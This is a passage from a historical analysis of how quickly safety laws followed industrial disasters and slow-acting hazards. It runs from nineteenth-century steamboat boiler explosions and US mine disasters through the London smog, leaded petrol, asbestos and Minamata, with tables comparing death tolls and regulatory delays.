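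Each major explosion in between prompted the government to do a little more. After one killed 13 people in New York harbor in 1824, a House bill on high-pressure boilers failed soon after leaving committee. After another killed about 60 at Memphis in 1830, the House told the Treasury to investigate. Steamboat owners refused to help, telling the investigators that explosions were none of the government's business. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to study boilers, which included blowing some up in a quarry. By 1836 the institute had recommended regular inspection, minimum standards and penalties.

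The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House would not act. On April 25, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) describes a meeting the mayor held the next day to call for action by Congress. The *Oronoko* had exploded on the Mississippi on April 21, and the *Pulaski* exploded off North Carolina in June, each killing about a hundred people. The House relented, and the bill became law on July 7, seventy-three days after the *Moselle* explosion.

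Nobody knows exactly how many people died on the *Moselle*. White gives 81, from a directory published in 1856. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives 151, and Invention & Technology's figures for passengers and survivors imply more than 180.

Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* was weak. The owner of a boat applied for an inspection and paid the inspector five dollars. The inspector then gave an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act did not require any particular test. Looking at a boiler reveals little, whereas a hydrostatic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure, can expose a weak one before it bursts. The act made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to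 pay them.

The rates that Langlois and colleagues calculate imply roughly 1,550 deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1839 and 1852. A correspondent of Scientific American recalled three explosions in a single week, which happened in April 1852 and killed more than two hundred people. Congress passed a much stronger act on August 30 of that year. An encyclopedia entry on the *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts over seven hundred deaths from explosions in the eight months before the act. That figure is probably too high for boilers alone, since the rates from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, and most explosions happened there.

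The 1852 act required a yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times working pressure, set a maximum pressure, and required a locked safety valve. It also created a federal inspection service and licensed engineers and pilots. Shipowners on the east coast tended to oppose it, but western owners had come to want a new system, partly because the government would now pay for inspections. They also got Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

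The historian John Burke argued in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) that mounting deaths and pressure from scientists and engineers wore down the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues object that steamboats were already getting safer. By their figures, explosions per mile travelled fell by more than half between the 1830s and the years around 1850. But travel roughly quadrupled over the same period, so average annual deaths rose by about 60 percent and newspapers had more of them to report.

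They agree that the 1852 act worked. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile were a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted, whereas the 1838 act had no detectable effect. However, better pumps and gauges spread at about the same time as the 1852 act and may explain part of the improvement.

Fressoz, in *Political economy of safety standards*, describes how the French government imposed technical standards on high-pressure steam engines in the 1820s, soon after they arrived from Britain. Britain had far more of these engines but left safety to their owners. Factory boiler explosions later killed many people in Britain and led to repeated demands for action but, as Bartrip (1980) points out in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, never to regular state inspection.

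### Four coal mine disasters

US coal mining allows a closer test, because the industry and the country stay the same and the government counted deaths throughout. The running death tolls below add up the yearly figures in *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines. They leave out deaths before 1900 and deaths from lung disease.

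On December 6, 1907, explosions in two connected mines at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 men and boys, the most in any American mine disaster. Accidents had already killed 13,078 coal miners since 1900. Thirteen days later, another explosion killed 239 at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania. Congress funded research into mine explosions in May 1908 and created a Bureau of Mines in 1910. *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin, 2010) reports that senators and congressmen had been proposing such a bureau since 1865, mostly on behalf of western states that mined precious metals. The industry's main association supported the bureau and had little to fear from it, since the bureau could study mines but had no power to inspect them.

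MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* shows how slowly enforceable federal rules followed. Federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines in 1941 but had no standards to apply. Congress adopted standards in 1947 without any means of enforcing them, and they expired after a year. In December 1951, an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners. Seven months later, and more than forty-four years after Monongah, Congress passed an act that provided for some enforcement. The online encyclopedia e-WV attributes the delay to lobbying by coal operators, who weakened one bill after another.

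Congress also faced a constitutional obstacle to regulating mines. The Supreme Court had confirmed in 1824 that Congress could regulate navigation between states, which covered steamboats, but as late as 1936 the Court treated mining as a local matter. States had their own mining laws, starting with the one Pennsylvania passed in 1870, six months after a fire killed 110 people at Avondale. Monongah is therefore a fair test of how fast Congress acted, but not of whether miners had any legal protection.

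The 1952 act concentrated on preventing major disasters, but the biggest killer underground was falling rock, which usually killed one or two men at a time. The act also exempted mines with fewer than 15 employees and set no fines for breaking its safety standards. Accidents killed 1.4 of every thousand coal miners in 1952 and 1.6 in 1967.

The explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, on November 20, 1968, killed 78 miners, and President Nixon signed a far stricter law on December 30, 1969. The law provided for four inspections a year of every underground mine, mandatory fines for all violations and criminal penalties for deliberate ones, according to MSHA's *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act passed*. By 1979 the yearly death rate had fallen to about 0.6 per thousand.

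The Sago mine in West Virginia exploded on January 2, 2006. One miner died at once and eleven others died while waiting for rescuers. Shortly before midnight on January 3, their families and a national television audience heard that twelve men had survived. Officials took about three hours to correct the report. Other accidents kept pressure on Congress. A fire killed two miners later that January, and an explosion in Kentucky killed five in May, four days before the Senate passed the MINER Act. Congress completed passage in June. The act required emergency plans, prompt reporting of accidents, better rescue teams and higher penalties, and the mining industry's trade association supported it. Some of the drafting was already done, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration had dropped draft rules on oxygen supplies and rescue teams a few years earlier.

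At Upper Big Branch, also in West Virginia, an explosion killed 29 miners on April 5, 2010. The House had already passed a broad mine safety bill in 2008, but it stalled in the Senate. In December 2010 a new bill won a House majority, 214 to 193, but it needed two-thirds under the procedure its sponsors had used. The industry opposed it, Republicans took control of the House the next month, and Congress passed no bill in response to the disaster. MSHA, however, used its existing powers to issue an emergency rule in September 2010, less than six months after the explosion. Coal dust had spread the blast, and the rule required operators to cover the dust with more crushed stone to keep it from exploding.

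A larger death toll did not bring a faster law in these four cases. A law came forty-four years after the 362 deaths at Monongah, thirteen months after the 78 at Farmington, and five and a half months after the 12 at Sago. No law followed the 29 deaths at Upper Big Branch. Yearly deaths don't predict the delay any better, since accidents killed 3,242 coal miners in 1907, 311 in 1968 and 23 in the year before Sago.

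Sago does not show that fewer deaths bring faster laws, because by 2006 Congress could amend an existing act and hand the work to an existing agency. Comparing only accidents after 1950 removes some of this problem. History News Network adds the 1976 disaster in Letcher County, Kentucky, where two explosions two days apart killed 26 people; the 1977 mine act followed. Leaving Sago out, laws came seven months after 119 deaths, thirteen months after 78 and twenty months after 26, and no law followed the accident that killed 29. These cases seem to give modest support to the proportional hypothesis, but not once Sago is included. Other disasters are not associated with any law. An explosion at Dawson, New Mexico, killed 263 miners in 1913, and Congress did not respond with any safety standards.

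### Black lung

Coal dust also killed miners by scarring their lungs. The disease, coal workers' pneumoconiosis or "black lung", takes years to develop, and a doctor who did not recognise it might record asthma or heart trouble instead. Britain began compensating miners for it in 1943. In the United States, deaths from the disease mounted for decades while almost none were known to be caused by it.

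President Johnson sent Congress a coal mine health and safety bill on September 11, 1968, ten weeks before the Farmington mine explosion. In the accompanying *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (Johnson, 1968), he wrote that accidents had killed over 5,500 miners since 1952, but he had no figure for deaths from dust disease, writing that "no one knows how many thousands more have died". Congress did not pass the bill.

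Television coverage of the Farmington mine explosion drew national attention to miners. It gave doctors and activists in West Virginia a larger audience for their existing campaign about black lung, although the explosion was unrelated to the disease. In February 1969, about 40,000 miners in the state went on strike without their union's approval to demand compensation for black lung. The state legislature agreed to their demand within weeks. The strike drew public attention to a disease that developed slowly, without an accident to make it news.

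The leaders of the United Mine Workers hindered reform for part of this time. Their president had praised the Farmington company's safety record while the mine was still burning. Early in 1969 they asked coal-field congressmen to put health and safety into separate bills, which would have made it easy to pass one without the other. Congress kept them together. The House Committee on Education and Labor's *Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* (1969), the committee's report on the bill, opens with the 78 dead at Farmington, though the bill also limited dust and paid benefits to miners disabled by it. The bill passed unanimously in the Senate and by 389 to 4 in the House, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money, a blog that covers labour history. Nixon disliked the black lung benefits, and widows of miners travelled to Washington to press him to sign, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's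 *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act*.

By 2014 federal officials had counted more than 76,000 deaths since 1968 to which black lung contributed, roughly twenty times the approximately 3,900 coal miners killed in accidents over the same period. Yet the first federal rule on black lung was added to a bill about explosions.

### The Triangle fire

New York factory workers asked for fire protection before the Triangle Waist Company fire of 1911. Shirtwaist makers, including Triangle's, struck in 1909 for better pay and conditions, and some wanted unlocked doors and usable fire escapes. In November 1910 a factory fire in nearby Newark killed about 25 women. New York's fire chief warned that his city could expect worse, but the state took no action.

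On March 25, 1911, fire broke out on the eighth floor of the building that housed the Triangle shirtwaist factory. Many workers on the ninth floor could not get out because one of the doors was locked and the fire escape collapsed. The fire department's ladders reached only the sixth floor. The fire killed 146 people, most of them young immigrant women. Many of them jumped to their deaths in front of a crowd.

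A fire prevention law for the city followed about seven months after the fire. The state also set up a commission with power to investigate any kind of factory, and by 1914 the legislature had passed more than thirty laws on its advice, covering fire drills, sprinklers, sanitation and working hours. Property owners complained about the cost. Two rising politicians from Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated the city, led the commission: Robert Wagner and Al Smith. Tammany had been unsympathetic to the strikers in 1909, but garment workers and their families had many votes, and after the fire it had good reason to compete for them.

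### Flixborough and Seveso

On June 1, 1974, a temporary pipe failed at a chemical plant near Flixborough in England. The escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. It was a Saturday, and far more would have died on a working day. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act became law sixty days later, but the bill was already in Parliament before the explosion. It came from the report of a committee that had finished its work in 1972.

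The rules that did come out of Flixborough took much longer, about a hundred months. The government asked a committee of experts how to control plants that could cause a major accident, and regulations requiring such plants to notify the authorities followed in 1982. Little of this work had been done beforehand, apart from the general framework of the 1974 act.

In July 1976 a chemical reactor overheated at Seveso, near Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. No people died in the accident, but thousands of animals did. About two hundred people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than seven hundred residents. In June 1982 the European Community, which then had ten member countries, adopted a directive that required operators of dangerous plants to identify what could go wrong, prepare emergency plans and inform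 people living nearby. Progress on the directive was slow partly because governments disagreed about how much they had to tell neighbouring states about plants near a border.

Mitchell, in *Signposts on the road to recovery*, notes that earlier dioxin releases may have been larger, but Seveso was the first in peacetime to affect a large civilian population. Seveso fits the idea of signal value because the chemical was frightening, poorly understood and invisible. Mitchell also argues that the response was possible because the European Community had grown from a customs union into a body that harmonised regulations. The accident caused no deaths but led to binding rules across Europe in seventy-one months. Britain took longer to introduce narrower rules after 28 deaths. Neither case fits Mitchell's observation that successful disaster laws usually pass within weeks or months.

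### Bhopal

The leak at Bhopal, India, killed far more people than any other accident in this section. On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide released a cloud of methyl isocyanate gas over the surrounding neighbourhoods. *Preliminary Reflections on the Law's Reaction to Disasters* (Weinstein, 1986) gives a toll of over 2,000, based on early news reports. Indian authorities later recognised more than 5,000 deaths, and some estimates exceed 15,000. A gas leak had killed a worker at the plant in 1981, after which a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published articles in which he predicted a catastrophe.

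India's first law on the Bhopal gas leak, passed in early 1985, gave the government the sole right to represent the victims in court. The Environment (Protection) Act followed in May 1986, seventeen months after the leak, but it mostly gave the central government power to make rules. The detailed rules on storing hazardous chemicals came only in 1989.

American politicians had a smaller problem at home. Weinstein cites a government count of 6,928 accidents involving toxic chemicals in the United States in five years that killed 135 people in total. But Union Carbide made the same gas at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of another chemical there killed nobody but sent more than a hundred people to hospital, and Americans could no longer assume that such accidents only happened abroad.

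The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law in October 1986, twenty-two months after Bhopal. It required companies to tell local officials what dangerous chemicals they held and to publish how much they released. Several states and cities, including New Jersey and Philadelphia, already had similar laws. Weinstein reports that the chemical industry mostly supported new efforts to reduce risk. As Wilson's theory would suggest, companies had an interest in reassuring the public. But they resisted publishing their routine emissions, a requirement that the House kept in a close vote. The act did not regulate how plants were designed or run. Congress did not order federal rules on preventing chemical accidents until 1990, after an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers.

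### Two disasters in April 2013

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them volunteer firefighters and other emergency responders. The same chemical had killed more than 500 people in Texas City in 1947. According to Weinstein, Congress responded to that disaster mainly with a compensation act eight years later. In 2002, a federal safety board had recommended that regulators do more about chemicals that react dangerously. No federal workplace safety inspector had visited the depot since 1985.

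Texas passed a modest law in 2015 on how to store ammonium nitrate. The Environmental Protection Agency strengthened its accident prevention rules in January 2017, forty-five months after the explosion, but did not add ammonium nitrate to the chemicals they covered. Chemical and oil companies had opposed the changes and asked the new administration to reconsider. Federal investigators had announced in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately, and the companies argued that an explosion caused by a crime was a poor reason for new safety rules. The safety board did not accept that the fire was arson, and the depot would have been dangerous in any fire. The agency delayed the rules, withdrew most of them in 2019, restored many in 2024 and announced another review in 2025.

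A week after the Texas explosion, on April 24, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. It held several garment factories that supplied Western brands. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered people back to work.

Unions had spent two years trying to get the brands to sign an enforceable safety agreement. At a meeting in 2011 Walmart objected to the cost. Two companies signed a version in 2012, too few for it to take effect. Most of the others still refused to sign after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed at least 112 workers that November. After Rana Plaza, people searching the rubble found the brands' labels, and dozens of companies signed the Bangladesh Accord within three weeks. It provided for independent inspections and let unions take a brand to binding arbitration, and unions later used that power. Gap and Walmart, worried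 about their legal liability, set up a weaker scheme instead. Bangladesh amended its labour law in July 2013.

The Accord was a contract, so no legislature had to pass it. It covered about 1,600 factories, and the companies that signed it could stop buying from factories that refused repairs. The Bangladeshi government had been in a weaker position, since many members of parliament owned garment factories.

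### The cases compared

The table gives some evidence that the number of deaths in a single event affects how soon rules follow. Apart from Monongah, each event that killed more than a hundred people was followed within two years by some kind of new law or agreement, while after several smaller events it took much longer. But this pattern is partly due to the choice of cases, which leaves out the Dawson explosion. Deaths that add up over time are a much poorer guide, as the coal mines show. A proposal was usually ready where rules came quickly, but West and Upper Big Branch show that having one was not enough.

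| Event | Event toll | Running toll before the event | Months to a binding rule | Did a proposal already exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Moselle*, 1838 | 81 to over 180 | About 650 on western rivers since 1825 | 2 (weak) | Yes, a bill the Senate had passed |
| Steamboat explosions, April 1852 | Over 200 | About 2,250 on western rivers since 1825 | 5 | Yes, recommendations from 1836 |
| Monongah, 1907 | 362 | 13,078 since 1900 | 535 | Only for a research bureau |
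| Triangle, 1911 | 146 | Not known | About 7 | Partly, in strikers' demands |
| West Frankfort, 1951 | 119 | About 95,000 since 1900 | 7 | Yes, the expired standards of 1947 |
| Farmington, 1968 | 78 | 100,930 since 1900 | 13 | Yes, Johnson's bill |
| Flixborough, 1974 | 28 | Not known | About 100 | Only a general safety bill |
| Letcher County, 1976 | 26 | 102,461 since 1900 | 20 | Partly, the 1969 act |
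| Seveso, 1976 | 0 | Not known | 71 | Partly, British work after Flixborough |
| Bhopal, 1984: India | Over 2,000 at first count | At least 1 at the plant | 17 for the act, 60 for detailed rules | No detailed rules |
| Bhopal, 1984: United States | None in the country | 135 in five years of toxic accidents | 22 (disclosure only) | Yes, state and city laws |
| Sago, 2006 | 12 | 104,578 since 1900 | 5 | Partly, abandoned draft rules |
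| Upper Big Branch, 2010 | 29 | 104,707 since 1900 | No act; 6 for an emergency rule | Yes, a bill the House had passed |
| West, Texas, 2013 | 15 | Over 500 at Texas City in 1947 | 26 in Texas; 45 federally, later mostly withdrawn | Yes, a recommendation from 2002 |
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | 1,134 | At least 112 at Tazreen | Under 1 for the Accord, 3 for the labour law | Yes, the unions' draft agreement |

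## Air pollution, lead, asbestos and mercury

Deaths from coal smoke and asbestos may go uncounted for years, and many are counted only in statistical estimates. After a mine explosion, rescuers can count the bodies. Coal smoke, however, kills people who already have weak lungs, mostly at home or in hospital, and the doctor writes "bronchitis" on the death certificate. Asbestos kills people decades after they first breathe it in.

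### Fog in the Meuse valley and Donora

In the first week of December 1930, a thick fog settled on about twenty kilometres of the Meuse valley in Belgium, among zinc works, steelworks and coke ovens. More than sixty people died. On December 6 the head of the provincial health commission announced that fog and cold alone had killed them. Residents objected that the fog had burned their throats and smelled of sulphur, according to Zimmer's *In a fossil fuel economy, air can become unbreathable*.

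Court-appointed experts took almost a year to conclude that sulphur compounds from burning coal were the main cause of the deaths in Belgium's Meuse Valley in December 1930, and that exceptional weather had contributed. Prosecutors charged nobody because no plant had malfunctioned (Zimmer 2014, *Première semaine de décembre 1930*). The authorities arranged for the meteorological institute to send telegrams when similar weather threatened. Mayors could then hand out gas masks or move the sick uphill, and factories would cut their emissions until the air cleared. Belgium did not pass a general law on air pollution until 1964.

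According to lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh, the disaster also led to a prediction, made sixteen years before the London fog of 1952, that a similar event in London would kill about 3,200 people.

Donora, Pennsylvania, was a town of about 13,000 people in a bend of the Monongahela River, with a steel plant and a zinc plant. Smog covered it in the last week of October 1948. By Friday evening doctors could hardly keep up with the calls, but the town still held its Halloween parade and Saturday's high school football game. Seventeen people died that Saturday and three died later. In the federal report, *Air Pollution in Donora, Pa*, Schrenk, Heimann and colleagues (1949) found that 5,910 people, 43 percent of the area's population, had felt ill effects. They could not identify one substance as the cause and suspected a combination of sulphur dioxide and fine particles.

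Schrenk and colleagues searched earlier death records and found that 19 residents of the borough had died in April 1945, compared with 17 in October 1948 and eight or nine in an average month. The air had been unusually still for part of that April too, and the death rate in nearby Pittsburgh was normal. But the deaths were spread over the whole month, and most of the certificates gave heart disease or stroke as the cause. Schrenk and colleagues thought smog had probably contributed. If so, it had killed perhaps ten people in a small town three years earlier, but these dispersed deaths did not become a public issue as the concentrated deaths of 1948 did.

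The superintendent of the zinc works denied responsibility for the deaths in the 1948 Donora smog, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Darkness in Donora*. US Steel, which owned the plants, settled 130 lawsuits for $235,000, or about $1,800 each, according to ABA Journal's *A deadly fog kills 20 in a Pennsylvania company town*. Congress passed the first federal air pollution law in 1955, but *Chemical Mixtures* notes that it mainly funded research. The first national air quality standards came in 1971, more than 22 years after the smog.

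### How many people the London fog killed

From December 5 to 9, 1952, fog trapped coal smoke over London. Farran points out in *The Great London Smog of 1952* that newspapers reported on the stopped traffic, burglaries and cancelled sport. The first estimate of the deaths came several weeks later, because someone had to calculate it from the registers.

The method is to count all deaths in a period, whatever their certified cause, and subtract the number that would have been normal:

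excess deaths = deaths registered − deaths expected

It is hard to decide how many deaths were normal and when to stop counting. *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*, published in early 1953 by Logan, the government's chief medical statistician, made the first careful estimate. Greater London registered 2,062 deaths in the week that ended on December 6, then 4,703 and 3,138 in the next two weeks. If 2,062 was normal, the excess was 2,641 in the first of those two weeks and 1,076 in the second, a total of 3,717. Logan also used the average for the same weeks in the previous five years, about 1,883 a week, which gave an excess of 4,075. He settled on roughly 4,000 and compared the peak death rates with those of the cholera epidemic of 1854.

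Logan stopped counting on December 20, but deaths stayed well above normal until the end of March. The Ministry of Health suggested that influenza was the cause. In a 2001 analysis, Michelle Bell and Devra Davis estimated the toll at about 12,000 over three months, Raloff reported in *Science News*.

Whether the higher figure is right depends mostly on how many people influenza killed. Between December 21 and the end of February, Greater London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same weeks a year earlier. In one London medical practice, about 6 percent of patients caught influenza that winter, and over a longer period about 0.2 percent of the practice's influenza cases were fatal. At those rates, influenza would have killed about 1,030 of London's 8.6 million people (8,600,000 × 0.06 × 0.002). To cause all the extra deaths, it would have had to infect four times as many people and kill twice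 as large a share of them.

This is a good argument that influenza does not explain all the excess deaths, but it does not prove that smoke caused the rest. One practice is a small sample. The comparison winter had no influenza epidemic, so its death count was probably low, which makes the excess look larger. The fog and the smoke of the following weeks probably killed well over 4,000 people, and perhaps as many as 12,000.

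Some of the victims were already close to death. *Are passive smoking, air pollution and obesity a greater mortality risk* cites an official British assumption that people who die in short pollution episodes lose two to six months of life on average. But the number of deaths rose in January, when it should have dropped below normal if the London fog had only brought deaths forward by a few weeks.

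### From the fog to the Clean Air Act

Ministers had high figures from the start, although the higher estimate came half a century later. On January 27, 1953, seven weeks after the fog, one member of Parliament spoke of 6,000 deaths, according to Hansard (1953), the official record of debates. Another, Norman Dodds, asked why there was no public inquiry when air and rail disasters that harmed fewer people led to one. A rail crash at Harrow the previous October had killed 112. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, replied that he was "not satisfied that further general legislation is needed at present" and spoke of broad economic considerations.

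The government took until May to decide on a committee and until July to name its chairman, the industrialist Sir Hugh Beaver. Farran quotes a November memorandum in which Macmillan wrote, "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy".

The Beaver Committee published an interim report in December 1953 and its final report a year later. It identified household fires as the largest source of smoke, and proposed that councils create areas where people could burn only smokeless fuel, with grants towards new fireplaces. Campaigners had been suggesting the same things for almost a century, according to HSJ, a magazine for health managers. Mosley writes in *Clearing the air* that the chairman of the National Smoke Abatement Society had proposed smokeless zones in 1936. The ready-proposal hypothesis therefore fits only in part, because the proposal was ready sixteen years before the fog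 and took another forty-three months after it to become law.

A backbencher, Gerald Nabarro, put pressure on ministers by introducing his own bill, which the Society had helped to draft. The government then introduced a weaker bill, which became law as the Clean Air Act on July 5, 1956. It banned dark smoke from chimneys, with many exceptions, and gave industry seven years to comply.

New York took only seven months to pass its first law after the Triangle factory fire, even though the fire killed far fewer people than the fog. One likely reason is that factory owners had to pay for fire safety, while smoke control imposed costs on nearly every household in a country where people loved their coal fires. George Orwell had defended these fires in a newspaper column in 1945, though he conceded that they were dirty and wasteful. Smokeless fuel was also scarce.

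The act let councils set up smoke control areas but did not require them to. Another fog killed about 700 Londoners in December 1962. Parliament passed a second act in 1968 to deal with councils that had done nothing. London completed its programme in 1980 and Greater Manchester in 1990, although the committee had expected the whole task to take ten to fifteen years.

Ordinary smoke killed far more people than the fogs did. The Beaver Committee reported that bronchitis killed 107.9 of every 100,000 people in England in 1951, compared with 2.2 in Denmark. In a population of about 44 million, that rate means some 47,000 deaths a year, nearly twelve times Logan's figure for the fog. Smoking and differences in diagnosis must explain part of the gap with Denmark, but Dialogue Earth's *The truth about London's killer fog* is right that contemporaries largely overlooked the everyday deaths, which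 were spread through the year and did not make headlines.

Some deaths from that smoke came much later. Hansell, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *Historic air pollution exposure and long-term mortality risks in England and Wales*, followed 367,658 people and found that those who lived with more black smoke in 1971 still had slightly higher death rates decades later. Phillips, Osmond and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the long-term consequences of air pollution in early life*, found that districts that burned more household coal in 1951 and 1952 had higher mortality between 1993 and 2012. This second study compared places, though, and places that burned a lot of coal also differed in other ways.

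### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped car engines from knocking. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. In October 1924, five workers who handled the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after violent hallucinations, and more than thirty others went to hospital. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol within weeks, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales.

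That month the US Surgeon General held a one-day conference in Washington. The companies argued that the deaths were a problem of factory safety and that motorists faced no comparable danger. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that harm to the public would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The conference left the decision to a committee of experts, who examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. They found no good grounds for a ban but cautioned that wider use might cause problems they could not yet see, and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926.

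For the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research. Robert Kehoe, the additive manufacturer's medical adviser, ran a laboratory that the company helped to fund. He argued that some lead in the body was natural and that it did no harm below a certain level. He asked critics to prove otherwise, which was difficult because few of them had a laboratory.

The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe's view. While measuring lead in rocks to find the age of the Earth, he had kept finding contamination everywhere. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their remote ancestors. Kehoe had shown that lead was common in people, but not that it was natural. Patterson and his colleagues then found that lead in Greenland's ice had risen steeply in the twentieth century.

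Patterson's work showed that people had absorbed lead, but not that it had hurt them. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published a study of baby teeth, which store lead as they grow. He compared 58 children who had a lot of lead in their teeth with 100 who had little. The high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test, and teachers rated them as more distractible. No doctor examining one of those children could have detected the loss. Two psychologists who had worked with the lead industry later accused Needleman of scientific misconduct, but official inquiries cleared him.

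American regulators had already begun to restrict leaded petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that most new cars would have from 1975 to reduce smog. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol and issued its first limits on lead in ordinary petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 average blood lead in Americans fell by 37 percent as the use of lead in petrol declined, and this persuaded the agency to tighten the limits sharply in 1985. A full ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

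Five deaths at one refinery led to a suspension of leaded gasoline sales within seven months, but the fuel's harm to children, which was far greater in total, continued in the United States for another seventy years.

### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, wrote in the inspectors' annual report for 1898 that asbestos dust had harmed workers' lungs. Under a microscope, the particles looked sharp and jagged. In 1899, a London doctor treated a man who said that the other ten or so people in his workroom had all died. The government took no specific action on asbestos for three decades.

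In 1930 Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and the engineer Charles Price reported that about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. None of those with less than four years in the industry had it, but about two-thirds of those with more than twenty did. Rules on dust in factories followed in 1931. The rules did not cover builders, shipyard workers or others who used the finished material, and inspectors rarely prosecuted anyone.

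Asbestos also causes cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll studied 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years at a factory in Rochdale. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. The company tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that is otherwise very rare. Some of the patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines. Britain banned the two types it considered most dangerous in 1985 and the remaining type, white asbestos, in 1999, a century after Deane's report.

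Mesothelioma typically appears thirty to fifty years after exposure. Because of this *latency*, the deaths so far understate the eventual toll, even when every doctor diagnoses correctly. If use of a material doubles every ten years and it kills people exactly thirty years after exposure, use doubles three times during the wait, so the deaths to date come from only an eighth of all exposure so far. For every person who has died, seven more will die even if the government bans the material that day. British asbestos imports peaked around the early 1970s, but mesothelioma deaths did not peak until the 2010s, at about 2,500 a year.

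The United States took longer to ban asbestos. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not shown that its rule was the least burdensome option. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the agency banned white asbestos, the only type still in use there, and gave some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to replace it. In June 2025, under President Trump, the agency told the court hearing an industry challenge that it would reconsider the ban. It dropped that plan in July after an outcry, so the ban stayed in force and the legal challenge continued.

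### Minamata

On May 1, 1956, the director of a company hospital in Minamata, a fishing and factory town in southern Japan, reported an unknown disease of the nervous system to the local health office. Patients stumbled, lost their sight and hearing, and had convulsions. Cats that ate fish scraps had already shown similar symptoms. By October, investigators had found about 40 patients, of whom 14 had died. In November researchers at Kumamoto University concluded that a heavy metal in local fish was the likely cause.

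The hospital belonged to Chisso, a chemical company that discharged waste containing mercury into the bay. In 1957 local officials asked the national health ministry whether they could ban the sale of fish from the bay. The ministry said no, reasoning that nobody had shown all the fish were poisonous. In 1958 Chisso moved its waste outlet to a river mouth, and people fell ill along a longer stretch of coast.

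The university team identified organic mercury as the poison in July 1959. That October the hospital director fed factory waste to a cat, which developed the disease. Chisso stopped him from continuing and kept the result secret. The company and its allies promoted other explanations, including explosives dumped at sea after the war and toxins from rotting fish. In December Chisso paid victims small sums of "sympathy money" under a contract that barred further claims even if its waste turned out to be responsible. It also held a grand opening for a water treatment unit that was not designed to remove organic mercury.

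A second outbreak in 1965, near another company's factory in Niigata, made the alternative theories much less plausible. The government officially blamed Chisso's mercury on September 26, 1968, more than twelve years after the first report and four months after Chisso stopped using the process because it was obsolete. Officials have since recognised about 3,000 victims of the two outbreaks. United Nations University's *Reducing the impact of industrial disaster surprises* described Minamata's recovery as still incomplete after four decades.

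### Separating the causes of delay

The delay between exposure and illness, honest dispute about causes, and industry-funded doubt often occur together and are easy to mistake for one problem, so the table separates them.

| Case | Regulatory lag | Latency | Dispute about the cause | Industry-funded doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meuse valley | 34 years to a general law | Days | Yes, fog or fumes | No clear evidence |
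| Donora | 22 years to national standards | Days | Yes, no single substance identified | No clear evidence |
| London | 43 months to the Clean Air Act | Days for the fog, decades for everyday smoke | Partly, over influenza | No clear evidence |
| Leaded petrol in the US | 48 years from the 1925 conference to the first limits | Years | Yes | Yes |
| Asbestos in Britain | 33 years to dust rules, 101 to a full ban | Up to five decades | Yes, especially before 1930 | Yes, mainly after 1930 |
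| Minamata | 12 years to the official finding | Months to years | Yes, until about 1959 | Yes |

The long gap between exposure and death would delay rules even if everyone were honest and every scientist agreed, because most of the deaths would not have happened yet. Researchers can shorten the delay by measuring something that changes early, as Needleman did with the lead in children's teeth.

People can dispute what caused a death when the illness has several possible causes. Bronchitis can come from smoke, cigarettes or infection, and a single death certificate cannot show which was responsible. Researchers usually address this with a comparison group, as Doll did with national death rates. Mesothelioma was easier to attribute because it has hardly any cause other than asbestos. Disputes about cause can be sincere, since Schrenk and colleagues had no obvious reason to protect the Donora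 zinc works and still could not say which substance had killed people.

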